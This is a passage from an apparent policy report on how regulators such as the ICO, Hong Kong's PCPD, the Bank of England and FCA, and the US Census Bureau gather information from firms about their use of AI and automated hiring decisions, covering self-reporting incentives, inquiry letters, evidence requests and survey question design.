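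Matching cannot rule out that the self-reporters were already about to improve, perhaps because a new manager wanted both to reduce pollution and to report violations. The facilities also supplied their own release figures. Toffel and Short cite a review of voluntary environmental programmes which found that participants did no better than non-participants, so the result for the Audit Policy may be partly due to its requirements.

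*Turning Themselves In*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examined which facilities reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to do so if inspectors had recently visited them, if they had faced enforcement, if the EPA had singled them out for attention, or if they were larger. The researchers found some evidence that laws in some US states giving self-reporters immunity from penalties increased reporting, but no evidence that laws keeping audit documents out of court did. In terms of the formula, raising p worked at least as reliably as cutting f. Inspected facilities may also have had more violations to report, but inviting firms to confess seems unlikely to do much if they expect nobody to check.

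### Pilots' reports to NASA

Aviation has gone further than pollution control in separating the people who receive reports of mistakes from the people who punish them. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed how little information people in aviation were sharing. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA analyses the reports, removes details that identify people and publishes findings. An FAA circular prohibits the use of the reports for enforcement.

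Reporting also protects a pilot if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA can still investigate and record the violation, but it may not impose a sanction such as suspending the pilot's certificate, according to AOPA's *NASA Reports*. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule by accident, have no violation on record from the previous five years, and have reported within 10 days of the event or of when they should have known about it. In the formula, q is close to zero because the report cannot be used against the pilot, and B is large because the report removes the sanction if the FAA catches the pilot anyway. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

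Pilots and others clearly trust the reporting system. NASA (2016) counted 92,228 reports in 2015, and by September 2017 NASA (2017) had received more than 1,485,000 and issued over 6,350 safety alerts, about one for every 234 reports. These figures measure willingness to report, not how often errors occur, because the total also depends on how many pilots know about the waiver. Toffel and Short note that US government auditors found that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme to measure how well the system works.

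An AI version of the pilots' reporting scheme would need changes. The reporting deadline would have to start when the firm learned of the problem, because an employer's scoring tool may run badly for years, whereas a pilot's mistake usually happens at a known time. A company's report may also pass through its lawyers, who will think about rejected applicants' claims as well as the regulator's fine, while a pilot reports alone.

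### What a regulator can offer

Confidentiality is the easiest term for a regulator to offer and to overstate. The regulator can promise not to publish the firm's name, to limit which staff see its answers and to ask the firm before releasing anything, but it usually cannot promise that nobody will ever obtain the answers. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the firm could sue over. It also exempts information if releasing it would harm commercial interests, unless the public interest in release is stronger. A regulator's promise cannot widen either exemption, but some regulators also work under laws that bar their staff from releasing what firms tell them.

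Toffel and Short used freedom of information requests to get the EPA's data on which facilities had reported themselves. This let scholars test the policy, but a firm's customers or competitors could have made the same request. Before firms answer, a regulator should therefore tell them what it might have to release. If the answers stay confidential, however, members of the public such as job applicants cannot learn which employers were involved or check the regulator's account of them.

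Anonymity gives stronger protection because the regulator cannot release a name it never had. However, the regulator then cannot ask follow-up questions, check answers against complaints or contact a random sample of the firms that did not reply. It may also get careless answers, since no one is accountable for them. A third party can solve part of the problem by recording which firms have replied and passing on the answers without names. But a reply from "a supermarket with 100,000 staff that screens video interviews" still identifies the firm to anyone in the industry, so the published version has to be vaguer than the original.

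Separating advisers from enforcers, as the FAA and NASA do, lets a firm ask "is this legal?" without alerting an inspector. A small regulator may not have enough staff to do this. Advisers who learn of serious harm also can't pass the case on unless the rules allow exceptions, and the wider the exceptions, the less firms will say. Without any separation, firms have to guess how individual officials will react. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see self-reports as a "red flag". One EPA inspector told them she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported itself, and another said he would be more suspicious. Yet inspections of self-reporters fell on average. A regulator in this position could publish what happened to firms that came forward, which takes little effort and corrects an exaggerated fear of inspection.

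Reduced penalties lower f directly, and some sandboxes similarly protect participants from fines. But the regulator can reduce only its own penalties. An applicant whom a tool has unlawfully rejected may still claim compensation, and the firm's admission to the regulator may help that applicant's case. The US states that kept audit documents out of court addressed this risk, but applicants could not use those documents as evidence. A discount also means a firm may pay less than an equally culpable rival that failed to notice its own breach.

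When the ICO wrote to employers in 2025, it kept its right to act on serious non-compliance. A regulator that gave up that right would be unable to stop a harm it knew about, and few regulators could defend that in public. But "serious" is the word most likely to worry the firms with the most to tell. The regulator can narrow it by listing in advance what it would act on, such as a false answer or a continuing harm that the firm refuses to fix, and by promising time to correct anything else. Firms with a standing duty to be open with their supervisor, as many in finance have, are in a different position.

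### One questionnaire, different consequences

Europe's data protection authorities have asked organisations the same questions on very different terms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, runs a joint exercise on one topic each year. According to its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, the authorities that volunteer write a shared questionnaire or audit guide and start at the same time. Each one decides whether to use it for fact-finding, for new formal investigations or to follow up existing ones.

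Most authorities have chosen fact-finding over formal investigation. In the 2025 exercise, on people's right to have their data erased, 23 of the 32 authorities did fact-finding and nine opened or continued formal investigations, according to *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The authorities received replies from 764 organisations, about 24 per authority. The 2024 exercise, on people's right to see their data, covered 1,185 organisations in 30 authorities' areas, according to IAPP's *EDPB's 2024 coordinated enforcement offers window into right of access*. In 2026, 25 authorities took up transparency, again using both approaches, Digital Watch's *EU watchdogs launch GDPR transparency sweep* notes.

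An authority that only wants to know how organisations handle requests can accept anonymous replies, because it does not need names. Organisations should then tell it more about backlogs and confusion, but it cannot make any particular one improve. A formal investigation needs an identified party from the start, and its questions will probably go to the organisation's lawyers.

National Law Review, describing the exercise on access, said that authorities would send questionnaires either for fact-finding or to decide whether a formal investigation was warranted. A firm would be unwise to answer the second kind as freely as the first, and a firm that does not know which kind it has received will probably assume that its answers could lead to an investigation. An authority that has not decided whether to open an investigation can say so, and can say what kind of answer would lead it to investigate.

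Combining anonymous replies with replies given to an investigator makes countries harder to compare. Suppose 20% of organisations in one country admit missing deadlines when they answer anonymously, and 8% in another admit it to an investigator. Organisations in the second country may miss fewer deadlines or be more cautious about admitting it, and an average of 14% describes neither country. The combined report can still show which problems come up everywhere, but to compare countries, the authorities would do better to separate the replies by the terms on which organisations gave them.

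### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

Critics of these terms argue that they make breaking the law cheaper. If a firm can install an untested tool, benefit from it for two years and then confess without punishment, the expected penalty falls from £20,000 to zero and more careful rivals are put at a disadvantage.

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme avoids this because the firm that confesses still pays what it would have expected to pay by staying silent. The EPA's rule on recovering gains works similarly, since a firm that saved $30,000 by breaking the law has to hand that money over. Neither answer is complete, because regulators can only guess at p, and it is hard to say how much an employer gained by screening applicants with a biased tool instead of hiring more recruiters.

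The evidence suggests that the effect of leniency depends on how much firms are given. Guerrero and Innes studied industries in US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states passed laws to encourage self-auditing. Laws that protected audit documents or gave limited immunity tended to reduce pollution and the need for government enforcement. Sweeping immunity raised pollution because firms had less reason to prevent it, so the critics are right about the most generous schemes.

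This seems at odds with *Turning Themselves In*, which found no sign that protecting audit documents led more firms to report. Both findings can be true if the protected firms audited themselves, fixed what they found and told nobody. This is good for the environment, but the regulator learns nothing, so a regulator that wants information has to tie the protection to disclosure.

A firm that can report its own wrongdoing at any time may wait until an inspection looks likely. ESMT Berlin (2018), a business school, describes a design in which the reward for reporting shrinks with each day of delay, at a rate linked to what the firm gains by waiting. The reward reaches zero at the next inspection and then returns to its highest level. In this design the reward is a subsidy, which few regulators could justify paying to an employer with a biased tool, but a discount on the penalty could shrink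 in the same way. The EPA's 21-day limit is a cruder way to discourage delay.

Leniency also depends on a threat of enforcement. If firms think they won't be caught, pF is zero and the £10,000 benefit of cooperating is all they gain by disclosing. A firm that expects the regulator to act on its disclosure would then come forward only if the reduced penalty were below £10,000.

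## Letters, meetings and documents supplied voluntarily

The ICO carried out its inquiry into automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026 and published the results on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the work as "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation".

### How the ICO ran its inquiry

The ICO took employers' names from web searches and providers' case studies, then narrowed the list by checking the employers' privacy notices or careers pages for signs of ADM, according to the *Introduction* to its report. This kept the ICO from writing to employers with no relevant tool, but it probably also favoured employers that are open about automation. Parts of the list were out of date, as some employers replied that they had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer needed it.

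The ICO wrote to 37 employers during 2025, then held 16 video meetings and 21 email exchanges. These total 37, so apparently every employer answered, although the executive summary mentions only "over 30". Few surveys get such a high response rate, but employers find it hard to ignore a letter addressed to them by name from a regulator that has reserved its right to act.

Employers explained how they used their tools, and some demonstrated them from the applicant's and the recruiter's side. They also sent privacy notices, equality and security assessments, and the records of personal data use that the law requires them to keep. The most revealing documents were data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), in which an organisation sets out the risks its use of personal information poses to people and how it will reduce them.

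The law changed during the inquiry. Until February 2026 the UK generally banned ADM, with exceptions. Since then employers have been able to use it on almost any of the usual legal grounds, provided they apply safeguards. The ICO therefore concentrated on issues that the old and new law treat similarly, such as human involvement and what employers tell applicants. It did not initially ask which legal ground employers relied on, because they might have been revising it, but it found out in many cases anyway. Its *Key findings* report that many employers relied on consent or contract, which the ICO thinks are unlikely to be appropriate for most recruitment.

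### Why a yes-or-no question would have failed

Most of the employers described their tools as decision support. Hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who would go forward, so the employers believed a human was making the decision.

The legal test is stricter. Someone must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, the ICO accepts that managers weighed up high-scoring applicants, but it frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring ones. For these applicants, a manager's click only confirmed the software's result, and in some cases nobody intervened.

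In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as automated decision-making (ADM). It contrasted this with a recruiter who reviews every applicant's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides each case, which falls outside the ADM rules.

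Both employers could truthfully say that a person sees the scores before anyone is rejected, and both would probably answer no if asked whether they use automated decision-making, but only one would be right. In the traffic-light case, neither yes nor no is accurate for the whole process, because a person decides on green applicants but not on red applicants in the same round.

The ICO has not published how many of the 16 employers it judged to be probable users of ADM had thought they were not using it. If 30 of the 37 employers thought the rules did not apply to them, at most 21 could have been right, so at least nine of the 16 were wrong. A yes-or-no question would then have found no more than seven of the 16, or 44%. If "most" meant only 19 employers, the minimum number who were wrong would be zero. The true number is probably high, since the ICO blames the missing safeguards on employers'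 belief that they were not using ADM. A regulator running a similar inquiry should publish this number, because it gives the sensitivity figure needed to correct survey answers.

Plainer questions may get better answers. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. People who would hesitate over a question about "solely automated processing" may easily answer one about rejections.

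### What the papers gave away

One employer used a chatbot to interview applicants and an AI score to decide whom to meet. When its data protection impact assessment form asked whether this was automated decision-making, the employer answered "unsure" and gave no explanation. It also rated the remaining risk as "very high", then went ahead without reducing it or consulting the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A new reply to the ICO's letter might well have been more polished, but the earlier form showed that the employer had considered the right question without resolving it.

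The ICO's *DPIAs* chapter describes another form consisting mostly of yes-or-no answers, with an unfinished risk section that identified no risks. One member of the legal team had written, reviewed and approved it. Several employers had no DPIA, and several existing forms were badly out of date. Most described the product the employer had bought but included little about which decisions it fed into, or whether its scores determined those decisions or only informed them. An employer with a form like that has probably not worked these things out, which is useful for a regulator to know before it relies on a confident letter.

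Material that applicants see can be just as revealing. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* chapter describes a privacy policy under which screening "may be automated", wording that leaves open whether it is. Another employer emailed applicants about their right to have a human review the decision but had no method for handling such requests. The email alone would have counted in the employer's favour, and someone would find the fault only by asking what happens after an applicant requests a review.

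The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* chapter describes an employer whose tool gives job applicants traffic-light scores. A red score does not necessarily rule an applicant out, but the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to applicants with red scores, so neither the employer nor the ICO could tell whether any reviewer had done so.

A demonstration shows what documents leave out, such as whether low scorers sit on the last page of a list or whether one button rejects them all. But it is rehearsed and usually uses sample data. Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (2026) and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. An employer's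 documents would be unlikely to mention these problems, but a regulator watching a demonstration can ask the employer to upload the same CV twice.

### What the inquiry leaves unknown

The 16 cases do not show how common ADM is among UK employers, and they are not a complete count even among the 37. The ICO saw no clear evidence of ADM at the other 21 employers, which could include some with careful human review, some that had dropped their tools and some whose documents gave too little detail to judge.

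The ICO also had limited means of checking whether employers did what they described. In the fairness chapter, "many employers reported" asking developers about bias testing, running trials or monitoring results. But according to the key findings, only "a few" regularly reviewed outcomes for bias and made sure that developers had tested for fairness. The ICO does not explain the difference. The two statements may cover slightly different things, or employers may have reported more than they could back up.

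It also saw no evidence of hiring managers using unapproved tools, but this is weak reassurance. A manager who pastes CVs into a public chatbot is unlikely to have told the legal department, and the chatbot will not be in the DPIA.

### What the 16 employers agreed to do

According to its *Next steps*, the ICO wrote to each of the 16 with its reasons and recommendations, and set a date for improvements. All 16 agreed to act, and the ICO asked them for further information to show that they had done so. It does not appear to have published anything since on what they changed.

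Employers can comply by giving every applicant meaningful human consideration, or by keeping the automated decisions and adding the legal safeguards. Human consideration is slow when thousands of people apply, so some of the 16 may keep rejecting people automatically with the safeguards in place, which the law now allows.

The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) announced a consultation on new ADM guidance, open until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint exercise. National authorities that take part could test whether employers elsewhere make the same mistake about human involvement.

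### Sixty organisations in Hong Kong, and no breaches

Hong Kong's data protection regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), has made similar inquiries with very different results. It began "compliance checks" on 60 organisations in February 2025 and published the findings that May in *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025). The organisations came from 11 fields, including banking, retail, medicine and government, and 43 had at least 100 staff. The PCPD did not explain in its announcement how it picked them.

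The PCPD repeated its compliance checks in 2026 with 60 organisations from a wider range of sectors (*The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations*, 2026).

| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations checked | 60 | 60 |
| Used AI | 48 | 57 |
| Collected or used personal data through AI | 24 | 24 |
| Of those 24: tested systems before use | 23 | 23 |
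| Of those 24: discussed AI at board level | 19 | 13 |
| Of those 24: kept the personal data collected through AI | 19 | 7 |
| Breaches of the law found | 0 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 24 organisations using personal data told the PCPD in 2026 that they had a "human in the loop", meaning that people kept control of the decisions. The other five said that people reviewed the system's output and stepped in only if necessary. Most employers in the ICO's inquiry believed much the same about themselves, and the deciding question in that inquiry was what happened to people with low scores.

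The clean result does not mean that Hong Kong's organisations behave better than British employers, because the two regulators asked about different tools. The PCPD asked about every kind of AI, including chatbots, text generators and software that reads scanned documents, much of which makes no decisions about people, whereas the ICO looked for tools that sort people. Of the 36 organisations that the PCPD left out of its detailed questions in 2026, 33 used AI but reported using no personal data with it. That answer deserves checking, since staff who type a customer's complaint into a chatbot are using personal data.

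Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 19 to 7 organisations keeping personal data. The 2026 group had a different mix of sectors, and organisations may have changed their practices or understood "retained" differently. The published totals are not enough to tell which of these explains the drop, but asking the same organisations again, and having them identify where the data is stored, would answer the question.

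Whether organisations could refuse is less clear than in the UK. The PCPD carries out compliance checks under its general duty to monitor compliance, and inspections and investigations under separate sections of the law, according to its *Enforcement Reports*. A former privacy commissioner wrote in a 2018 letter to the South China Morning Post, *Why Cathay Pacific data breach warranted an investigation from the outset*, that failing to cooperate or giving false information is a crime in an investigation but not in a compliance check, which the regulator would normally close once the organisation promised to follow its advice.

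By that account, an organisation could decline, or mislead the PCPD, without committing an offence. It would still be taking a risk, because an investigation can follow a check, a point made in another letter in the South China Morning Post defending the office. The former commissioner also wrote that a check would not determine whether anyone had broken the law. If that is still true, "no contravention" means that the answers revealed no problems. The PCPD's announcements do not mention any refusals, but it may have reached a round number like 60 by replacing organisations that declined.

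### The opening letter

A regulator planning its own inquiry can keep the first letter to a page. It should tell the organisation why it is receiving the letter ("your supplier names you as a customer" is enough), that a reply is voluntary, what the regulator would act on and who will see the answers. It should also accept "we stopped using it" and "we don't know" as replies, since both are informative and a firm that feels obliged to answer fully may guess.

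The ICO told employers at the outset that it wanted to know how far they were using automated decision-making. This was fair, but it also invited their lawyers to start with whether their tools fell into that legal category. A regulator can be equally honest by writing that it is inquiring into "how applications move through your hiring process and what part people play". It should ask for existing documents, with their dates, and discourage the organisation from writing new ones. It should also ask to meet a recruiter who uses the tool every week as well as the data protection officer.

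Email works for documents and figures that someone has to look up, but questions that are likely to need follow-up are easier to handle in a meeting. The ICO does not report whether its 16 meetings uncovered more than its 21 email exchanges. Another regulator could record what it learns from each meeting and email exchange, and use that to decide how to divide its staff's time.

### Questions about steps, and the evidence to request

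The ICO explains automated hiring to jobseekers by following one application. The person submits it, the system analyses it and scores or ranks it, and high scorers move on. Questions to an employer can follow the same steps and focus mostly on the applications that don't move on. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* treats rejecting someone as a significant decision, just as it does shortlisting them.

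| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| What happens to an application with the lowest score, until the applicant hears back? | A live walk-through of one, and the rejection email |
| How many applications were in each score band in your last hiring round, and how many in each band went forward? | The counts, exported from the system |
| What does the recruiter see first, and can they reject people in bulk? | The recruiter's own screen, and the training slides |
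| When did someone last overrule a low score? | The number of times it happened, and one example |
| Who set the weights and the cut-off score? | The current settings and the date of the last change |
| What happens when a rejected applicant asks for a person to look again? | The log of requests and their outcomes |
| What did you know about the tool when you bought it? | The DPIA in every version, and the supplier's test results |

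None of these questions requires the employer to know what ADM is. The regulator can check the employer's account against the figures in the answers. Suppose an employer writes that recruiters review every application. In its last round, the tool marked 300 applicants green, 500 amber and 1,200 red. The system's log shows that recruiters opened 290 of the green applications, 200 of the amber and 30 of the red, so they never opened 1,480 of the 2,000 (74%). If they spent 13 hours on the 520 they opened, they averaged 90 seconds on each, and the regulator can ask what a recruiter does in that time.

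A low number of overruled scores is weaker evidence, because recruiters may have read the applications and agreed with the software.

Some systems keep no such log. The regulator can then ask for a list of reference numbers for rejected applicants, choose 20 at random and ask the employer to show who considered each one and when, with the applicants' names removed. If nobody considered 10% of the rejected applicants, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). If nobody considered 20%, the chance is about 1%. The calculation does not hold if the employer picks the 20 cases or writes up its reasons for the rejections after receiving the request.

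### Signs of a prepared answer

Prepared answers often don't address the question asked. An employer asked what a recruiter clicks on may reply that there is "meaningful human involvement at every stage". It may quote its policy when asked about last month, or describe in detail how managers choose the shortlist and then go straight to the interviews, leaving out any steps in between. Two employers with the same supplier may send the same paragraph, which probably gives the supplier's view rather than their own.

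Document dates are also worth checking. If an employer finished its DPIA a week after the regulator's letter arrived, it records how the employer wants to describe its process and may be a poor guide to how the process worked in the previous hiring round. The regulator should ask for the earlier version, or for confirmation that there was none. In a demonstration, it should notice whether the presenter opens any low-scoring applications without being asked.

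Careful, honest firms also consult their lawyers and tidy their papers, so none of this proves concealment. But it does give the regulator a reason to ask for something nobody can have rehearsed. For example, the regulator can ask the recruiter to share their screen, sort the latest completed round from the lowest score upwards, and explain what happened to the first person on the list.

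## Voluntary surveys of firms

A survey can put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of firms and count the answers, but it can't examine individual cases as a caseworker can, for example by asking a recruiter on a video call to open the lowest-scoring application. The reliability of the results depends on which firms reply and how they interpret the questions. Both have caused problems for the best-known UK series on AI in finance.

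### Four surveys of UK financial firms

The Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, ran joint surveys in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The first went to almost 300 firms, of which 106 replied. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covers the third survey, does not give the number of firms invited. It thanks the supervisors of the surveyed firms for their support, so some firms probably heard about the survey from the official who oversees them.

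In 2026 the regulators also offered a public web link to the survey. The launch notice, quoted in Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), described the survey as voluntary and gave firms until 31 July to reply. The FCA can compel firms to answer questions but chose not to for this survey. Because the link was open, the survey has no meaningful response rate.

| Year | Replies | Already using it | Subject of the survey |
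|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 | about 67% | Machine learning |
| 2022 | 71 | 58% | Machine learning |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | AI, with new questions on generative AI |
| 2026 | 196 | 86% | AI, including generative AI and agents |

The FCA regulates roughly 40,000 firms, so the 2026 replies come from about one in 200. Without assumptions about the firms that did not reply, the true rate for the industry could be almost anything. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

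Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on AI agents, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Of those 105 firms, 84 (80%) had deployed agents, and two (2%) had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The share of all 196 firms with agents would be 43% if none of the other 91 had them, and 86% if every AI user among the 91 did. The published 80% is nearer the top of that range, and it may be too high, because firms with agents may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire.

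Firms were more willing to let agents act within limits. Of the full respondents, 46% had agents that act under predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes.

The 2024 report also gives a 2% figure for full autonomy, but that is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the two are not directly comparable. The median respondent in 2024 had nine AI uses, while large international banks had a median of 49, so percentages of uses reflect big banks far more than small lenders.

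Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. In 2024, 34% had claimed "complete understanding" of the AI they used, but that question included systems they had built themselves, so the two figures do not show a decline.

The problem grows as firms buy more of their important systems. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. When asked how such a system was tested, a firm often passes on what the supplier told it, so the regulator would do better to ask the supplier.

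Ninety-four percent of the full respondents had firmwide AI policies or principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half periodic reviews. Firms had little reason to invent such an unflattering gap. Some of those that reported monitoring may have overstated it, so the monitoring figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Growth, different firms or a different question

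The regulators warned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit direct comparison, so the rise from 58% to 75% to 86% may not reflect steady adoption.

The 2019 figure supports the warning. Reported use of machine learning fell from 67% in 2019 to 58% in 2022, but few people believe that financial firms were abandoning it. With so few replies, chance alone or a different set of firms could produce a drop of that size. Starting the series in 2022 therefore makes the growth look steeper than starting it in 2019.

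A change in the mix of sectors could raise the share of respondents using AI without any firm adopting it. In 2024, 95% of the 19 insurers and 94% of the 18 international banks used AI, compared with about 65% of the other 81 respondents, most of them UK banks. The mix alone could raise the overall share from 75% to 86% only if insurers and international banks grew from 31% of respondents to about 70%. A shift that large is unlikely, so the change in mix probably explains only part of the rise.

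Within a sector, too, firms that don't use AI have little reason to open a link to an AI survey, which would push the 2026 figure up. But the regulators counted firms that had not completed the full questionnaire, which may have brought in non-users who would otherwise have given up. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

The surveys' subject also widened from machine learning to AI. An insurer whose staff drafted letters with a chatbot might have answered no to a survey titled "machine learning" and yes to one about AI. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, and most of those products did not exist in early 2022. Part of the increase therefore comes from real adoption of tools that earlier surveys had no reason to cover.

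Other evidence makes some real growth almost certain. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that AI use among businesses with 10 or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. But economy-wide figures can't show how much of the finance survey's 28-point rise is real growth.

The Bank of England and the FCA could better measure the change in AI use by comparing firms that replied in both 2024 and 2026. Suppose 50 firms did, and 37 of them used AI in 2024 and 42 in 2026. Use in that group would have risen from 74% to 84%, and a change of respondents could not be the reason. The regulators could publish this comparison without naming any firm. It would still cover only firms willing to answer surveys, and it would not show whether the rise came from adoption or from a change in the question.

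A survey can test how changing a question affects the answers by giving the old version to a random half of its sample and the new version to the other half. This method needs many replies. With 98 firms in each half, a difference between 86% and 78% could be due to chance, so a regulator with 196 replies would do better to use a question that a larger survey has already tested.

### One American question, three wordings

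In November 2025, the US Census Bureau ran, almost by accident, the largest test of how question wording affects measured AI use. It widened the AI question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from use in production to use in any business function, and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

The jump differed by industry, so no single correction factor can connect the old series to the new one. According to Allen, the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services and 7.5 in manufacturing. Calculating from his percentages gives rises from about 23% to 33% and from about 5% to 12%, respectively. Professional firms appeared almost five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

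The reported share using AI rose even more among large firms. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart that appeared to show their use of AI slowing down, with about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answering yes. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's files that the new question put the share at about 30% by February 2026 and about 40% by October. A policy based on the 12% figure would have reflected only the small part of large firms' AI use that goes directly into their products.

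Even the broader wording may miss a lot of AI use. The main European survey names eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production. Applying the European pattern to American data from early 2025, the St. Louis Fed projected that 34% of US firms would use AI for some purpose, twice the 17% that the reworded question found. Its economists suspect that a list of specific technologies reminds firms of uses that a single general question does not. American firms may differ from European ones, but two special editions of the Census survey that asked more detailed questions also found higher rates.

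Survey results also depend on who answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use at 18% of US firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives, weighted the same way, found 78% at about the same time. Greater AI use by large firms explains only the rise from 18% to 32%, so the remaining 46-point gap must come from differences in the firms sampled, the people replying and the questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which also surveyed executives, reports that 69% of firms were using AI, based on nearly 6,000 respondents in four countries.

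In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again because an executive order had told US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Firms now see a question about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the former name. Willison wondered whether the new name would affect the results. The examples have changed too. The 2025 version mentioned machine learning and voice recognition, while the latest mentions marketing, coding and customer service. If the measured rate changes, it will be hard to tell whether the name put firms off, the examples prompted more of them to say yes, or firms had adopted more AI. Under the 2025 wording, the rate rose from 17.3% of US businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

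### Larger samples in the UK

The UK government's survey of AI adoption avoids some of the finance survey's weaknesses. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in October 2026, interviewers telephoned a representative sample of businesses between January and April and completed 3,503 interviews. Beforehand, the researchers ran a pilot and cognitive tests, in which people explain how they understand a draft question. Afterwards, they held 50 longer interviews with businesses that had taken part.

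Interviewers who phone selected firms can record how many refuse and can ask for someone who knows the answers. They will still miss uses that nobody at head office knows about. A sample of all businesses contains mostly small ones, so such a survey can't replace the finance regulators' survey of banks and insurers.

The first wave, in early 2025, found that 16% of businesses used AI, 5% planned to and 80% did neither, according to Technopolis Group, one of the firms that carried it out. The Bank and the FCA had reported a few months earlier that 75% used AI, but their figure describes a group of financial firms, many of them large, rather than all British businesses.

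Two other UK figures are harder to reconcile. The ONS reported AI use by 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees in June 2026. The government's UK Business Data Survey for 2026 put it at 82% of large businesses that handle digitised data, which nearly all of them do. The ONS counted firms that use at least one AI technology, while the data survey counted those that use AI for at least one purpose. That difference, the timing and who answered may each have contributed to the gap. A regulator quoting either figure should also state the question asked.

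Financial authorities have the same difficulty across borders. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, that surveys were among their main tools, and that differing definitions made results hard to compare. It encouraged authorities to align their terms and indicators. This is sensible, but an authority that adopts a shared definition breaks its own series, as the Census Bureau did. Asking both the old and the new question for one round takes a little space and shows how large the break is.

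### Drafting the questionnaire

In a survey, as in a meeting, asking what happens to a job application or a loan request works better than asking "Do you use AI?" Even with a good definition of AI, the person answering that question has to know every system the firm runs and decide which ones count. A survey of employers could instead ask, "In your last hiring round, did software score, rank or reject any applicants before a person had read their applications?" The choices could be "all", "some", "none" and "don't know".

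Surveys should offer "don't know" as an answer because it stops people guessing. Allen cites earlier research which found that most Census survey respondents who don't know the answer choose this option. A regulator can treat a high rate of "don't know" answers as a finding. If 30% of banks don't know whether a supplier has added AI to their fraud software, the regulator can ask the supplier next.

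If a firm bought its AI system, the regulator can ask for the product's name and whether the firm holds the supplier's test results. A firm with no technical staff can answer both questions, and the regulator can check the answers against what the supplier reports. The regulator should also ask for the respondent's job title. If compliance officers report half as much AI use as IT managers in similar firms, the answers depend partly on who replies.

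Respondents drop out of long questionnaires. In the 2026 finance survey, 91 firms answered some but not all of the questions, so the questions the regulator most needs answered should come first. Reading the draft aloud to ten firms takes a few days and will expose most misunderstandings.

### Questions firms would rather not answer

Some answers could get a firm into trouble, and it may lie even if the regulator promises to publish only totals. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method called randomised response, which hides each answer behind chance. One common version works like this. The person filling in the form thinks of a relative's birthday, which the regulator cannot know. If it falls between January and April, they answer yes whatever the truth is. Otherwise they answer truthfully. About a third of birthdays fall in those months, so:

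share saying yes = 1/3 + (2/3 × true share)

Suppose 300 firms are asked whether they have rejected applicants whom no person considered, and 150 say yes. About 100 of them were told to say yes. The other 50 or so come from the roughly 200 firms that answered truthfully, so the true share is about 50 out of 200, or 25%.

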